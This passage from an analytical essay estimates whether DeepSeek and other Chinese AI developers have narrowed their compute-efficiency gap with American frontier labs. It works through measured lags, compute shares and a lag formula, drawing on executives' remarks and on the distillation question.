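Measured lags support the first premise. Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, and estimates from late 2026 are close to that. V4 Pro, DeepSeek's best model at the time of the meeting, was about 8 to 10 months behind.

Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months is longer than any of these. He may have been counting models that American developers had finished but not released, since, according to the transcript, he described the gap with a large unreleased model as still considerable. He may also have meant how long DeepSeek would need to reach today's frontier, which is usually longer than the backward-looking lag.

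Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, also pointed to unreleased models when he spoke at a summit in Beijing in January 2026, days after his company's stock-market listing. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* quotes him as saying that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", while Wang (2026), in *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*, quotes him as saying that it "may actually be widening". According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, his reason was that American companies have many models they haven't released. A co-founder of a newly listed company has little to gain from talking down Chinese progress, which makes the remark more credible. None of these accounts gives a figure for the gap.

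Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one, but they make it grow over time only if American developers now hold models back for longer than they used to. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch, but there is no comparable public record for 2024.

Several other experts disagree with Tang and told DW that some benchmarks of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 showed the gap narrowing or fully closed. As with V4 Pro, the result depends heavily on which benchmarks they meant.

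Even if the lag has stayed the same, the argument is flawed because the frontier now moves faster. A seven-month lag used to equal 3.5 ECI points and now equals about 8.2. At 28% more compute per point, those gaps correspond to 2.4 and 7.5 times as much compute, respectively.

The same lag therefore represents about 3.2 times as large a gap in compute as before. Chinese developers' share of compute must have shrunk by more than that factor before a constant lag implies any gain in relative efficiency. (The factor is rough, because the 28% comes from Llama models without reasoning training, and reasoning training explains part of the faster progress.)

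### The share of compute

Chip counts suggest that DeepSeek's share shrank by more than a factor of 3.2. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 24,500 H100 equivalents in January 2025, roughly 1/16 of OpenAI's stock at the time. Liang reported 20,000 in May 2026, which was 1/87 of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. That is more than a fivefold decline, although the two DeepSeek figures come from different sources and the earlier one may be too high.

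The national picture is less clear. Executives at the January summit said that American computing infrastructure was one to two orders of magnitude larger than China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, but an estimate for a single date can't show a trend. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware had been catching up on several measures of computing power and data transfer, although major bottlenecks remained.

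G, however, is based on the training compute of individual models, and by that measure DeepSeek's share has not steadily declined. DeepSeek-V2, released in the spring of 2024, used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 1/26 of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released a month later. V3 used about an eighth of that estimate. If Liang's figure of one-twentieth refers to training runs, V4 Pro's share in 2026 was slightly higher than V2's in 2024.

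Growth rates support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's training compute rose by a factor of 2.9 in the 16 months between V3 and V4 Pro. If frontier training runs grew fivefold a year, they grew by a factor of 8.6 in that time, and DeepSeek's compute relative to theirs fell by a factor of 2.9. That is still less than 3.2. Frontier runs may also have grown more slowly, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5.

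DeepSeek's share of the chips therefore seems to have shrunk, but its share of training compute may not have. It could have kept that share up by putting more of its chip time into final runs. That would be a sensible use of scarce chips, but it wouldn't lower G.

### Inputs other than compute

The third premise defines efficiency as whatever part of capability compute doesn't explain. Expert annotation and answers from rival models both raise capability while adding almost nothing to recorded compute, so both count as efficiency. For example, a developer that hired a thousand mathematicians to write problems would appear to be using its chips more efficiently.

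Liang's account only partly fits the premise. Yicai quotes him as saying that all the differences in talent, model capabilities and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". Yet in the same meeting he named expert annotation as the main gap and said that time limited its growth, according to The Lowdown's translation. He could reconcile the two statements by arguing that American developers began annotating earlier because they had more chips and money, but extra chips today still wouldn't give DeepSeek the annotation it lacks.

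Compute also affects efficiency directly, because developers find better methods by running experiments. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's researchers get fewer chances to experiment than their American counterparts and are less experienced as a result. According to Geopolitechs, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said at the January summit that Chinese developers use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while companies like OpenAI have plenty left to explore new designs. Lin also said that scarcity forces Chinese teams into optimisations they would otherwise never attempt. Neither man offered evidence of which of these opposing effects is larger.

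Tang proposed a different measure, "Intelligence Efficiency", which is the gain in intelligence per unit of resources invested. He asked whether increasing training data from 10 terabytes to 30 or 100 is worth one or two billion dollars if the improvement is tiny.

Intelligence efficiency is useful to a developer planning its budget, but it can't replace G. In Ho and colleagues' fit, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each extra operation adds less than the one before. A developer with a twentieth of a rival's compute therefore gains 20 times as much capability from its next operation, even if both use identical methods. The constrained developer would score far higher on intelligence efficiency simply because it has less compute.

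### Liang's numbers in the lag formula

The formula for estimating G from the lag was

G = r(ga)^T

Here r is the constrained developer's share of the frontier's compute, g is the yearly growth of frontier compute, a is yearly algorithmic progress and T is the lag in years. With Liang's r of 1/20, a g of 5, an a of 3 and a lag of 15 months, the calculation is

G = (1/20) × (5 × 3)^1.25 = 29.5 / 20 ≈ 1.5

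On these assumptions, DeepSeek would need 1.5 times as much compute as a frontier developer to reach the same capability. The next table gives this multiple for other lags and rates of progress, with r fixed at 1/20.

| g | a | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 11 |
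| 5 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 45 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 12 | 36 | 320 |

The row with a g of 5 and an a of 3 uses the older, slower estimate of algorithmic progress. Replacing the 3 with 6, the more recent estimate from Ho and colleagues, gives a combined rate of 30 a year. This is close to the rate in Epoch AI's data from September 2026, in which the frontier gained 14 ECI points a year, equivalent to a factor of 32 in compute. The row with a g of 1 covers the case in which frontier training runs have stopped growing. The last row uses Scher's median rate for catch-up progress, which suits a developer that learns from stronger models.

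Increasing the lag from Liang's 12 months to his 18 multiplies G by 3.9 if a is 3, and by 5.5 if a is 6. Even the smaller factor is about as large as the gap he described in 2024. If a is 6, a lag of 10.6 months means DeepSeek is as efficient as the frontier, while a lag of 15.5 months means it needs four times as much compute. Liang's loosest version of the lag, one to two years, gives a G anywhere from 1.5 to 45 for the same a. His remarks are therefore too imprecise to show whether the gap has narrowed.

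Measured lags give a more definite result. At a lag of nine months, in the middle of the measured range for V4 Pro, G is between 0.19 and 1.3 in all four rows. For the gap still to be fourfold at that lag and a combined rate of 30, V4 Pro must have used almost a third of the frontier's compute, about six times Liang's figure of a twentieth. Liang's figure could be that far off if it referred to chip stocks and DeepSeek put a much larger share of its chip time into one run than its American rivals did.

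### One developer in 2026 against all of China in 2024

A G below four in 2026 shows that the gap narrowed only if G was four in 2024, and the two figures compare different things. Liang's earlier estimate, translated by ChinaTalk, compared China's best capabilities with the best anywhere. Yicai's summary of his 2026 remarks compares DeepSeek with leading American companies. By then DeepSeek wasn't China's best, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in the same week as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, was about three months closer to the frontier.

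Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a better match for the 2024 claim. It was about five months behind the frontier when it was released in July 2026. At a combined rate of 30, frontier developers could by then have matched its capability with about a quarter of the compute of their newest model. G would be four only if K3 had used nearly as much compute as that model.

That is unlikely. K3's pre-training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro. This is about a third of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which gives a G of 1.3. Leading American models of 2026 may have used more compute than GPT-5, which would lower G, while K3's unknown post-training compute would raise it. The estimate for K3 includes any benefit from American models' outputs, so it doesn't show how efficient Moonshot would be on its own.

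The same formula doesn't clearly give four for 2024 either. Suppose DeepSeek-V2 was 4 to 14 months behind, the range Epoch AI found for Chinese models. With its compute at 1/26 of Sonnet's and a combined rate of 30, G is between 0.1 and 2.0. Progress was slower before September 2024, and a lower rate would reduce these values.

The formula gives Liang's fourfold gap only with a lag of 13 months and a much faster rate, such as the catch-up rate in the table's last row. If those values are right, DeepSeek's gap fell from about fourfold in 2024 to about 1.3-fold in 2026. With the slower rates, the gap was already below fourfold when Liang made his estimate, and there is no clear evidence that it has narrowed since.

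Liang knew DeepSeek's training results in detail and may have had good information about American methods, so the discrepancy doesn't prove him wrong. He may have compared methods at equal scale, which the formula can't do because it infers efficiency from finished models. Published figures make it unlikely that the best Chinese developers still needed four times the frontier's compute by mid-2026, but they don't show that those developers have become relatively more efficient since 2024.

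### What each explanation predicts

If compute explains every remaining difference, as Liang told investors, then G is 1. With a twentieth of the frontier's compute, DeepSeek should be 10.6 months behind at a combined rate of 30, or 13.3 months behind at a rate of 15. These estimates are consistent with the lower end of his range and slightly longer than the measured lag. More chips should then shorten the lag by a predictable amount. At a rate of 30, quadrupling DeepSeek's share of compute would cut it by five months.

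DeepSeek's own target would take more than that. Yicai reports that the company wants to cut its lag, now 12 to 18 months, to between three and six months. With efficiency unchanged and a rate of 30, cutting 9 to 12 months would require 13 to 30 times DeepSeek's present share, or between two thirds and one and a half times the frontier's compute. In the Chinese transcript, Liang says he wants to reach the target with "one part in several" of America's compute. If that means a fifth, DeepSeek would also have to become roughly three to seven times as efficient relative to the frontier. His target thus depends on efficiency gains that his explanation of the gap leaves out.

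If Tang is right, Chinese models will fall further behind when analysts count from the date American developers finish their models. Anyone could check this if those developers published the dates. Other executives were also cautious about the coming years. Lin (Justin Lin in The Decoder) put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that people from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai thought the sector too stretched to rival the American giants. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. According to Geopolitechs, he thinks Chinese teams can catch up fast once someone has shown a technical path works. That would help them match existing capabilities but wouldn't put them ahead.

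Those who credit distillation would expect the lag to lengthen when Chinese developers lose access to American models, even if they keep all their chips. The lag should grow most in new fields, where developers have few good examples of their own. The effect should be delayed, because developers can keep training on answers they have already collected.

Those who credit efficiency would expect little change after such a cut-off. They would also expect other developers to get similar savings from the published Chinese methods. One developer has found that its test models reached a lower loss with Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention than with a similar mechanism. If scarcity drives the savings, as Lin suggested, G should rise once Chinese developers have plenty of chips. Liang told investors that American developers haven't learned to keep costs low because they don't have to. If they run short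 of compute, they may learn quickly, and G would then rise without any change in China.

The explanations will be hard to separate because the restrictions on rented chips took effect in November 2026, just as American developers were trying to stop distillation. A longer lag in 2027 would fit both the compute and the distillation explanations. DeepSeek may be the clearest test, because it is adding chips quickly and Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges with Claude to it than to Moonshot, MiniMax or Alibaba. If DeepSeek's lag shrinks while those of the other three grow, the efficiency explanation will be the hardest of the three explanations to defend.
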